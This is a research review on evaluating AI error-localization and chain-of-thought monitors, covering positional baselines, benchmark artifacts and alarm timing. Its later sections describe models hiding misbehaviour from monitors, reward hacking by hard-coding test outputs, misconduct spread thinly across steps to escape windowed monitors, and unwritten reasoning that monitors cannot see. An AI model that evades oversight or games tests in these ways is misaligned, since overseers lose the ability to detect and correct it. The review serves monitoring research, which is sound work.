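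Six of ten published results on Who&When beat the best of the three rules. Naagarajan and Streif couldn't rerun the systems, so they compared the reported accuracies with the rule's score, allowing for the uncertainty in that score. The strongest result, from the RAFFLES system, was 51.6% on the automatically assembled teams, where always naming the first step gets 15.9%. The benchmark's original GPT-4o results didn't beat the best rule. On Magentic-One, GPT-4o found fewer errors than the last-step rule, and OpenAI's o1, with 13.8%, found the error in one more run than that rule.

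Adding more rules makes the test stricter. For example, always naming step 2 is right in 26.0% of the runs by automatically assembled teams, slightly more than GPT-4o's best result in the original paper (25.5%). A positive lift therefore only shows that a monitor beat the rules included in the test. Naagarajan and Streif didn't repeat their significance tests with the larger set of rules, but the strongest published systems still score well above all of these rules.

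Current models also beat the stricter rules. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of runs by automatically assembled teams and Claude Opus 5 in 50.8%. Both scored 35.7% on the hand-built team, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so the models' order is uncertain, but the scores are well above 26.0% and 13.4%.

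The same paper shows why a positional baseline would help with weaker monitors. Qwen 0.5B scored 22.2% on the automatically assembled teams, while the 7B version scored 12.7%. A habit of naming early steps could explain the smaller model's higher score, since it is probably not the better debugger. A simple classifier trained on the 7B model's internal activations reached 47.6%, which the paper presents as evidence that the activations contain information missing from the model's answers. Position could account for some of that score, since the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because always naming step 2 scores only 26.0%.

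### Clues within a single step

Position is only one way to find a labelled step without understanding what went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) proposes four tests for whether a score shows that a monitor checked the faulty step against the rest of the run, and applies them to three benchmarks. Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, takes runs by several agent systems and injects one error into each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. AFTraj mixes injected and natural errors, and the monitor must identify the first faulty turn. In Aegis, the monitor must identify which agents in a conversation were at fault.

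The first test, input restriction, is whether a predictor can find the label from only part of the input. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step, then picks the highest-scoring one. They tested it on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Using only the agent's written reasoning, it found the injected error in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks. It also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs by another system, smolagents. When given whole ALFAgent runs, GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors and Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, found 57.2%.

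The classifier gave the most weight to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". It may have picked up traces of how the errors were injected, or the mistakes may have been obvious from a single step. In one run, the agent argues that a CD will do in place of a cellphone, which a careful reader could question without seeing the other steps. In another, it claims that the book it was looking for "has been accounted for", and only the earlier steps show that this is false. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't determine which explanation is right. Either way, a high score on these runs doesn't require comparing steps.

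ALFAgent's runs have a second clue to where the error is. Their logs contain no reasoning after the injected error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning is correct in 310 of 311 runs.

The second test, cue following, checks whether a monitor uses a clue by moving the clue and leaving the error where it was. Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for every step after the error, which moved the point where the reasoning stopped to the end of the run. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. None of the 361 correct answers the two models had given at the old stopping point moved to the new one.

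The results were very different for monitors trained on the benchmark's labels. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models, each twice, and all four versions scored between 99.7% and 100% on runs from tasks they hadn't seen. With the added reasoning, scores fell by 98 and 99 points for the two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 36 and 31 points for the two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the same text lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by only 4.5 points, so the text itself wasn't very confusing. The fine-tuned models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

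However, at most 8.4% of any fine-tuned model's answers moved to the new stopping point, and most of the wrong ones fell elsewhere after the error. Xu and Gao also measure the drop in accuracy, because counting only the answers that moved with the clue would have missed the problem. The experiment covers one agent system and two small models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to others. But it shows that a near-perfect score on unseen tasks can depend on a quirk of how the benchmark was made.

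The third test is residual accuracy, a monitor's accuracy on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong. It needs a companion figure, because

monitor's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = gains − losses

where gains are the share of runs that only the monitor gets right and losses are the share that only the predictor gets right. Who&When Pro also includes video agents, and for one of them the last-step rule is right in 123 of 168 runs. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, a residual accuracy of 60%. But it also missed 39 errors that the rule found, so overall it was 7 points worse than the rule. With the other video agent, GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of 748 runs. It scored 53.6%, almost the same as the rule, and found only two of the 348 errors that were one step earlier.

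The fourth test, aggregation, checks whether a ranking depends on the metric or the mix of failures. On Aegis, a rule that blames every agent, which is Monitor D's strategy applied to agents, has an F1 of 49.2%, while GPT-4.1 has 50.0%. When an answer counts only if it names exactly the right set of agents, the rule scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

### Injected and natural errors

Injected errors avoid much of the disagreement among annotators because the person who injects an error knows which step it is in. But these errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves, which is why Yeadon and colleagues used only natural errors.

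The table compares four monitors on AFTraj's test set, which has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. Each monitor receives a run one turn at a time, and the first turn it flags counts as its answer. Scores are the percentage of failures for which that answer was the right turn. The word classifier uses only the current turn, while the activation classifier uses a language model's internal state after the model has read every turn so far. Only these two monitors were trained on other AFTraj runs.

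| Failures | Word classifier | GPT-4.1 | Activation classifier | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected (108) | 65.7 | 48.1 | 77.8 | 63.9 |
| Natural (55) | 20.0 | 54.5 | 30.9 | 54.5 |
| All (163) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 82 failures right, but only 36 of these were the same. The classifier did better on injected errors, and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones. They tie because about two-thirds of the test set is injected, and at that proportion the two leads happen to cancel.

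The mix also decides first place. If w is the weight on injected failures, the activation classifier's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, in points, is

lead = 13.9w − 23.6(1 − w)

The activation classifier and DeepSeek tie when w, the weight on injected failures, is 63.0%. Injected failures make up 66.3% of the test set, so the classifier comes first by two failures. If injected and other failures had equal weight, DeepSeek would lead by 4.9 points. The interval for the value of w at which they tie runs from 38% to 92%, so the data don't settle which of the two is better, even at the published mix.

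The kind of task explains part of this difference. Every coding failure in the test set is injected, for example, while most failures in the agentic tasks are natural. When Xu and Gao looked only at the 68 agentic failures, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the interval included zero.

They then took 468 agentic failures from the wider AFTraj collection and compared a classifier that uses a turn's words with one that uses only its structure, such as its producer, length and position in the run. The word classifier did better on injected errors, 64.2% to 44.6%, but no better on natural errors, 58.1% to 63.1%. Injected errors therefore had more recognizable wording even when the kind of task was held fixed.

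The results on natural errors are more relevant to anyone choosing a monitor for real agents. A single score over both kinds of error depends mostly on how many of each the benchmark's makers included.

### When position is evidence

One objection to all of this is that errors do occur more often in some places than others, and a good investigator would use that fact, just as a mechanic inspecting a broken engine would consider which part usually fails first. One classifier found 63.1% of natural errors without reading their content.

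A step's position is informative partly because of how the label is defined. If the target is the earliest decisive error, an early step is a better guess than a later one that looks equally bad. Qi and colleagues tell their monitor to prefer the earliest step among similar candidates. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) give another reason to favor early steps in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* After a mistake, an agent often runs into error messages and failed retries, which look worse than the mistake itself. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 led to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the later steps trying to recover. Their method therefore raises a step's score when later suspicious steps depend on it. The last step's score can't be raised this way because no steps follow it.

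Subtracting a positional baseline doesn't penalize a monitor for using position. If the last-step rule is right 60% of the time and a monitor that combines the rule with careful reading is right 75% of the time, the monitor has a lift of 15 points. The correction only removes credit for what the rule could achieve alone. However, it can understate the skill of a monitor that reads well but ignores position. Naagarajan and Streif say that a negative lift means a monitor hasn't demonstrated skill, but doesn't prove that it ignored the content. Residual accuracy helps because it shows whether the monitor finds errors that the rule misses.

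An evaluator should subtract the baseline when claiming that a monitor can locate errors by reading, or when comparing results from different benchmarks. The last-step rule scores 96% on the retail runs without reading them, while Qwen2.5-7B reads flawed Omni-MATH solutions and scores 33%. Someone deciding whether to pay for a monitor also needs to know the difference between its score and the rule's, because the rule is free.

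Subtracting the same baseline from two monitors' scores on the same traces can't change their order, so reporting the baseline next to the scores is enough. A developer also needs the raw accuracy, since that is how often the monitor will point to the right step.

The skill score divides by the gap between the baseline and 100%, so it can become extreme when that gap is small. On the retail runs, the internal-state method by Naagarajan and Streif trails the last-step rule by 85 points. The rule is only 3.6 points below 100%, so the method's skill score is about −23, which is harder to interpret than the plain difference.

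Whether position deserves credit also depends on where the pattern comes from. If it comes from a labelling convention, it is better to score those runs separately. Naagarajan and Streif did this for 38 failures with a decisive step that replay could verify, and the best positional rule fell to 44.2%, against 42.5% for random guessing. If the pattern comes from how errors were injected, it won't appear in real failures.

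A pattern that comes from the agent's own behaviour is real evidence, but it may apply only to that agent. On the airline tasks, naming the last step was right for 88% of the failures by Llama-3.1-8B and 15% of those by Qwen2.5-7B, which more often failed by making a harmful change. A monitor that learned to blame the last step from Llama's runs would usually be wrong about Qwen's failures, so its use of position needs testing on agents it wasn't trained on.

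## Detecting an error and locating it in chain-of-thought monitoring

Evaluators usually ask a chain-of-thought monitor for one verdict on the whole trace, such as whether the model cheated, and compare it with one label. They rarely ask it to name a step. All four worksheet monitors would pass a whole-trace test, because each flags something in a trace that contains errors. Monitor D also flags clean traces, but this would lower its score only if the evaluation included them.

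### One verdict per trace

In this kind of scoring, recall (or sensitivity) is the share of bad traces that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of clean traces that it leaves alone. Two common scores combine them:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

G-mean² = recall × specificity

A monitor that flags every trace has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it gets 0.5 on the first score and 0 on the second. A coin flip gets 0.5 and 0.25.

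The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses the monitor's suspicion scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the alarm cut-off changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table shows results for four of the eight monitors in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues when they judged solutions without the reference answer. The G-mean² column is the product of the two columns before it.

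| Monitor | Recall | Specificity | G-mean² | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.252 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.632 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.698 | 0.844 | 0.901 |

DeepSeek has the highest recall because it flags 94.5% of all traces. Its AUC is slightly below chance, so its stated confidence doesn't help separate flawed solutions from sound ones. Qwen does little better than chance on any of the combined scores.

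Recent evaluations of chain-of-thought monitoring mostly use scores like these. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports "percent uncaught", how often a monitor fails to flag a run in which the agent completed a side task. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports the recall of a monitor that sees only the inputs and the chain of thought. This recall is meant to describe Astra more than the monitor, since a lower value suggests that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information.

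Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, trained a small monitor that takes a description of a behaviour, such as giving in to pressure from an authority, and judges whether that behaviour shaped the trace. They tested it on 15,971 traces covering 11 kinds of behaviour and scored it by G-mean². With specific descriptions, the monitor averaged 0.696 and the best general model averaged 0.683. With broad descriptions, they averaged 0.668 and 0.551. QwenGuard-8B, a safety filter, averaged 0.113 on the specific descriptions, less than half of what a coin flip would score.

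OwlSight comes close to producing a location. It splits a long trace into overlapping windows, scores each one, and averages the two highest scores to reach its verdict. The highest-scoring window would give a reviewer a rough idea of where to look. But the labels apply to whole traces, so Yan and colleagues had no way to check whether that window was the right place to look.

*MonitorBench*, another 2026 benchmark, varies how a planted piece of information enters the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues report its finding that models were easier to monitor when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning than when a planted hint mainly affected the final response. The location of evidence in a trace can therefore affect even a verdict on the whole trace.

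There are good reasons not to ask a monitor which step went wrong. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaviour, leaves out localization. Its researchers found no fully verifiable datasets showing whether a solution contains misbehaviour at all, and they chose a yes-or-no verdict to keep the labels as unambiguous as possible. If the only decision is whether to let a run through, a correct alarm is enough even if its explanation is wrong, but a person who has to investigate the alarm needs more than a verdict.

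### The physics study

Yeadon and colleagues measured detection and localization on the same traces. They selected physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions.

According to the final labels, which are based on work by physicists and by debating language models, 130 solutions have a right answer and no error, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but a false step.

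Most of the errors in those 24 are minor. Eight were in lines of reasoning the model dropped or claims it later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that didn't change the requested result. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One of those two questions asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain quantity up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the question was about the resonance frequency, which also falls.

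Eight monitors judged every solution under several conditions:

- **No answer.** The monitor sees the problem and the complete solution.
- **Unverified answer.** It also sees the reference answer, with a warning that this might be wrong.
- **Certified answer.** The prompt says that the reference answer is correct, and warns that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.
- **Revision.** The monitor first gives a verdict without the answer, then sees the certified answer and may change its mind.

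The monitors reported whether the solution contained an error, which step contained the first error if there was one, and how confident they were. Exact localization is the share of the 107 flawed solutions in which the monitor named the labelled step. Both scores are averages over the eight monitors.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
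| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Revision | 0.783 | 0.418 |

With the certified answer, the monitors seem to detect errors fairly well, but they still fail to name the first false step in more than three-fifths of the flawed solutions. Doubtful labels explain some of these failures. On 19 flawed solutions where the physicists and the debating models chose the same step as the final label, exact localization was 0.382 without the answer and 0.632 with it. Errors that everyone agrees on are probably also easier to find, so these figures don't show what the monitors would score if every label were right.

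### Checking the answer instead of the argument

A program can score well on detecting errors without locating any of them. Suppose it flags a solution whenever the final answer differs from the reference answer, without reading the steps. It flags all 83 solutions with a wrong answer and misses the 24 with a right answer and a false step, so its recall is 83/107 = 0.776. It never flags a sound solution, so its specificity is 1. Its exact localization is zero, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.888, well above the monitors' average of 0.796 with the same information.

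The monitors' gains came from the solutions where this rule works. On solutions with a wrong answer, seeing the certified answer raised average recall by 0.299. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, recall changed by −0.083, with an interval from −0.196 to 0.030. This result gives no evidence of an improvement and is too imprecise to establish a decline. Among solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

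The certified answer also hid most of the difference between strong and weak monitors. Without it, Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and Qwen3-32B had 0.528, close to chance. With it, they flagged 98.8% and 96.2% of the wrong-answer solutions.

The revision condition shows the same thing within individual cases. Once monitors saw the answer, they flagged 93.8% of the flawed solutions they had first passed if the final answer was wrong, but only 18.0% if it was right. Revealing the answer also led monitors to withdraw more of their alarms than simply asking them to reconsider did. The increase was 41 percentage points on sound solutions, where the alarms were false, and 19 points on solutions with a right answer but a false step, where the alarms were correct.

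### Early, exact, late and missed

Yeadon and colleagues sort the monitor's result for each flawed solution into four outcomes. A flag is early if it comes before the first false step, exact if it is on that step, and late if it comes after. The error is missed if the monitor passes the solution or names no step. The table gives the share of each outcome.

| Outcome | No answer | Certified answer |
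|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| Exact | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| Late | 0.209 | 0.347 |
| Missed | 0.383 | 0.165 |

Seeing the answer more than halved the number of flawed solutions that monitors missed, but it increased late flags more than exact ones. When a monitor flagged a flawed solution and named a step, the step was right about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. The share of flags that came too late rose from 34% to 42%.

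Balanced accuracy counts a late flag as a full success, while exact localization counts it as a failure, the same as a miss, so neither score would show that misses had turned into late flags. If a trainer restarts from the flagged step, early and exact flags both remove the first error, and their combined share rose from 0.408 to 0.489. But the share of flawed solutions where a restart would keep the error also rose, from 0.209 to 0.347.

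Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the monitors may have worked backwards from the conclusion. On the worksheet, if the answer to part (a) was known to be wrong, a monitor could start at step 8, trace the wrong value back to step 6 and stop there, missing the false claim in step 5. The study can't confirm this. The extra flags were also on solutions that the monitors couldn't fault by reading alone, so they may have picked a plausible step near the end because something had to be wrong.

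### Swapping the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much seven of the eight monitors depended on the certified answer by changing only that answer and keeping the solutions the same.

In the first experiment, monitors reviewed 82 solutions with a wrong final answer and were told that this answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer. It was also 39 points lower than when they were given no answer, so the false answer did more than remove the help that a true one gives.

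With the false answer, monitors often passed even solutions whose errors they had located without it. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the exact step when it saw no answer. It passed the solution in only 2 of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 (55.4%) when the wrong answer was certified as correct. Strong monitors were also affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flag rate fell from 84.1% without an answer to 26.8% with the false one, and Fable 5's fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

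The second experiment reversed this by certifying a wrong answer as correct for each of 50 sound solutions. Each wrong answer was one that another model had given to the same question. The share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 199 cases, a monitor flagged a solution it had passed when given the true answer, and in 165 of those (82.9%) it blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the final answer. A developer who followed these reports would look for errors in steps that were correct.

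Even a benchmark with clean traces would reveal few of these invented errors if its reference answers were correct, because those answers would match the solutions.

A monitor can reasonably rely on an answer that its prompt describes as correct. If the answer is reliable, a solution that disagrees with it must contain a mistake somewhere. But wrong reference answers are common enough to matter. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the supplied answers incorrect or physically defective. Without their corrections, monitors would have been given wrong answers certified as correct, even though no one had planned this as an experiment.

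A deployed monitor usually has no reference answer, so results obtained without one better indicate how it would perform. This also applies to agent failures. Comparing Who&When scores from tests that provide the task's correct answer with scores from tests that don't would confuse the ability to find the error with the benefit of having the answer.

### Judging a trace as it is written

All of these conditions give the monitor a finished solution. Yeadon and colleagues also showed the monitors each solution one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and asked whether the current step introduced the first error. They counted a solution as flagged if the monitor flagged any step, and took the earliest flagged step as the error's location. All the figures below come from monitors that were not given the reference answer.

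| Score | Finished trace | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Exact localization | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Missed errors | 0.383 | 0.422 |

Monitors did worse on all three scores when they judged solutions one step at a time, but the comparison changes several things at once. The monitor can't see how the solution turns out, and because it judges every step separately, its false alarms add up. Specificity ranged from 0.967 for Fable 5 to 0.178 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a monitor like DeepSeek would interrupt about four in five sound solutions. If sound solutions have about 10 steps and false alarms are independent, these specificities correspond to flagging about 0.3% and 16% of correct steps.

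The prompt may also have made localization worse. Under it, the monitor had to assume that the earlier steps had already been checked and judge only the current one. If the monitor detected while reading step 6 of the worksheet that step 5 was false, it could only flag step 6, which would count as a late flag, or flag nothing.

A live monitor signals that something is wrong by raising an alarm at a particular moment, and it may also mark a particular step as the cause. If the error is at step 5 and the monitor marks step 5 but raises the alarm at step 6, the location is exact and the alarm is one step late. For a finished trace, only the location matters, because the monitor reads the whole trace before answering. During a run, the delay can matter more, since the agent may delete a file or send a message before the alarm. Yan and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of an incident in which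 its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to that analysis, a chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Recall over finished traces would count an alarm raised a day after the breach equally.

An early flag may also be judged differently during a run than afterward. If monitor D raises an alarm at step 1 of the worksheet, the alarm is false at that point because nothing has gone wrong yet. But an error follows at step 5, so someone scoring the finished trace might call D's verdict correct.

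*AgentForesight* (2026), which tests monitors that read agent runs step by step, has them name both a responsible agent and a decisive step when they raise an alarm. It uses these scores:

step recall = exact hits / failed runs

step precision = exact hits / all runs with an alarm

Suppose a monitor raises alarms in 80 of 100 failed runs and 40 of 100 successful ones, and correctly names the decisive step in 36 of the failed runs. Its step recall is 36/100 = 0.36 and its step precision is 36/120 = 0.30. A separate score gives the average distance between the named step and the decisive step, over failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. None of these scores shows how long the monitor waited before raising an alarm.

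Researchers who monitor physical tasks have given more attention to timing. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark of errors in household tasks, sorts first alarms into early, on target, late and missed, almost the same categories as in the physics study. It reports false alarms on correct attempts separately. In its step-level score, only the step where the error begins counts as positive, so an alarm one step later counts as a false alarm, not a detection.

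*PROVIA* (2026), a method for detecting mistakes in first-person video, instead sets a false-alarm rate that users will tolerate and measures recall at that rate. At a threshold allowing one false alarm every two minutes, 82% of its detections on a set of cooking videos came before the person's next step. The median detection came 9.3 seconds after the mistake ended. That may be soon enough for a cook to fix the mistake, but an agent can take several irreversible actions in that time.

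The threshold may not carry over to new runs. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, one monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on the test runs. Another monitor's AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers controlled for how much of each run it had seen. All 262 failures in that collection ended when the robot ran out of time, so the length of a run was a strong clue to whether it had failed.

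The timing of an alarm also affects how much it saves. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulates a monitor that stops a coding agent when its actions become too repetitive. On average, the monitor stepped in 32% of the way through the run, with a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%. However, the reported lift of 1.02 suggests that its alarms were barely more precise than stopping every run would be. With a much stricter threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

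### When the problem is easy to see

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far better localization than the physics study. Its monitor checks reasoning as a model writes it and stops the model at the first unsafe step. A step is unsafe if it misreads the task, makes an invalid inference or goes badly off course. On 600 traces, the monitor identified the first unsafe step 92.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for a PRM. It also let about 98% of valid reasoning continue.

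The kind of error probably explains most of the difference. Four of the six sources of traces were attacks that disrupt reasoning, for example by making a model repeat itself endlessly or drift from the question. In the taxonomy's example of drift, a model adding up sales of hair clips starts discussing when the paper clip was patented. The monitor did worst on logical fallacies, where it found the step 77% of the time. Annotators also agreed closely on where these errors began, with a kappa of 0.89.

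Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) compare easy and hard cases more clearly in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They changed one step in a model's chain of thought, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked it where. When they had inserted an irrelevant step, the four models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. When they had deleted or paraphrased a step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits. Knowing that something had changed barely helped the models locate the change unless it stood out. A monitor tested only on conspicuous problems could therefore seem much better at locating problems than it would be when they are concealed.

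### From honest mistakes to misconduct

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes three things that monitoring should catch: mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies. The physics study covers only genuine mistakes, which the models had no incentive to hide. Yeadon and colleagues present their results as evidence of how evaluations can mislead and don't estimate how well the monitors would detect deliberate sabotage.

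Monitoring can't always aim to locate the first false step, because a trace can contain serious misconduct and no false step. A model that writes "I'll hard-code the expected outputs so the tests pass" may be describing its plan accurately, and every later step may be accurate too. A benchmark for locating misconduct would need another target, such as the first step that serves the forbidden aim. Yan and colleagues label a whole trace as sabotage if it contains concrete steps toward an unauthorized objective, even if the attempt fails.

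When a model states its intentions this openly, locating the problem may be easier than finding a subtle error in physics. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which argues for this kind of oversight, reports that misbehaving models often say what they are doing in their reasoning. It also warns that the opportunity is fragile, because a model might learn that someone is reading. Several experiments reviewed in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) support the warning. In one, models penalized during training for bad reasoning still cheated but wrote innocent-looking traces. In another, models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their traces.

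Misconduct may also be spread over many steps that look harmless. Suppose an agent lists the files in a project, opens one that contains a password, copies its contents into a test file and publishes the tests. A developer might do any one of these things on an ordinary day, but together they expose the password. Experts could reasonably choose the second, third or fourth step as the one where the misconduct began, so an exact-match score would depend mainly on the convention for choosing that step. OwlSight could also miss this kind of misconduct, because its verdict averages only the two most suspicious windows, and evidence spread thinly over a long trace might not make any window look suspicious.

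The closest evidence comes from two kinds of error that Wang and colleagues include, reasoning that loops and reasoning that drifts from its goal. In a loop, each repeated check can be correct, and the only fault is the repetition. Their monitor therefore receives all the earlier steps, and it located 97% of the errors of each kind. This shows that a monitor can find faults that aren't visible in any single step. But nobody had tried to disguise the loops and digressions as normal work.

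**Unwritten reasoning.** A monitor can only locate an error in reasoning that the model writes down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report on its tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected. One is models' need to reason in writing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a wider range of tasks, puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra did so well on those tasks.

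The trend is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at the basic task of predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains.

If a model makes a mistake without writing it down, the first false statement in the trace may be a consequence of that mistake. A monitor that names this statement is still scored as exactly correct, because the annotator who sets the reference label reads the same text and can't locate the error any better. A trace can also contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* shows, with school mathematics, that a model can depend on its written trace to reach the right answer even though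 the derivation in the trace is wrong. The monitor would then correctly locate an error in the text that didn't carry over to the model's answer.

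## What a good localization score should reward

On the worksheet, segmental F1 ranks monitor B first, while the first-error hit gives A and C full credit and B none. Both scores are calculated correctly, so an evaluator choosing between them has to decide which monitor should rank first, preferably before seeing the results. Seven requirements seem reasonable, but each has an objection, and some conflict with each other.

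### Wrong steps, right steps and flags everywhere

A score should depend on which steps the monitor called wrong. Boundary scores don't, so a monitor that got every label on the worksheet backwards would have a boundary similarity of 1 and a WindowDiff penalty of 0. Monitor D benefits in the same way on a trace without errors, because flagging the whole trace creates no boundary. Reversed labels contain all the information, and a developer could flip them, but only after discovering that they were reversed, which takes a score that distinguishes wrong from right.

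A good score shouldn't reward flagging everything either. Translation evaluation has a similar matching problem, because two annotators may mark the same error with different start and end points. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the overlap by the length of the shorter span. In one example, a human marked characters 811 to 871 and another annotation covered 805 to 845. They share 34 characters and the shorter span has 40, so the overlap is 0.85, which passes a threshold of 0.8. IoU would divide by the 66 characters the two spans cover together, giving 0.52. Dividing by the shorter span would also give a perfect 1.0 to an annotation that flagged the whole text, since it would contain every marked error.

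This rule allows for unclear boundaries, but it also gives D credit for flagging the whole worksheet. That flag contains all of the error in part (a), so the overlap is 1. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of models that evaluate translations, matches flagged and labelled spans one to one. If D's single segment can match only one error, D finds one of the two errors with no false alarms and scores 0.667, the same as A.

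When a missed error would be catastrophic, someone should read every step, but they can decide that without a monitor flagging every step.

### Distance and step cuts

Moving a flag closer to the error should never lower the score. Huet and colleagues also want slightly better predictions to score slightly better. WindowDiff fails even the first, weaker requirement near the end of a trace, unless the evaluator pads the ends. In a 100-step trace where only step 50 is wrong, a flag on step 60 gets a penalty of 22/83 = 0.265, while a flag on step 100, five times as far away, gets only 19/83 = 0.229.

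A harder problem is that neighbouring steps can have little to do with each other. Step 10 of the worksheet is next to the error in step 11, but it belongs to part (b), which is correct. A developer who follows a flag on step 10 will check the wrong calculation. Partial credit for flagging a nearby step is safest within one line of reasoning, and a list of step numbers doesn't show where that line ends.

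Splitting the same text into steps differently shouldn't change the score. Suppose someone splits step 11 into ten short lines, all labelled wrong. The F1 of a monitor that flags steps 5 to 8 and misses part (c) then falls from 0.889 to 0.444, although neither the text nor the monitor's flags have changed. Counting characters instead of steps prevents this if the monitor marks the text itself. If it returns step numbers, the score still depends on the split, because longer steps make each flag cover more text. Counting characters also gives a long copied table more weight than the short false claim above it.

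### One mistake with many consequences

A score for debugging should count each mistake once, no matter how many later steps it affects, but F1 over steps doesn't. If part (a) continued for another 20 steps that relied on step 5, a monitor that flagged only steps 5 and 11, where the two mistakes began, would get an F1 of 0.148.

Deciding what counts as one mistake is difficult. If a model independently uses the same wrong formula in parts (a) and (c), a teacher might see one misunderstanding, while a developer who has to correct both parts might count two mistakes.

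### Early and late flags

Early and late flags can deserve different penalties, depending on how people use them. A late flag is worse for a trainer who restarts from the flagged step or a developer who reads only from that step onward. But an early flag is worse for a trainer who penalizes the flagged step, because a late flag may still fall on a step that inherited the error.

Two benchmarks for agents that break rules treat early alarms in opposite ways. *StepSafe* (2026) counts an attack as stopped if the monitor intervenes at or before the step where harm occurs, so an alarm at the first step always succeeds on this measure. Other measures in the benchmark count the false alarms. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, give no timing credit for an alarm before the agent's first forbidden step. Their early intervention rate is

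early intervention rate = alarms from 0 to 3 steps after the first forbidden step / rule-breaking runs with an alarm

A monitor with 847 hand-written rules raised an alarm in 86% of the rule-breaking runs, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, compared with 0.24 for random timing. More than three-quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, a problem that recall alone would not have shown.

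The rate leaves out runs without an alarm, so a monitor that caught one run in a hundred at the right moment and raised no alarm on the rest would get a perfect rate. Felicia and colleagues therefore also multiply the rate by recall, which gives the rule-based monitor a score of about 0.20.

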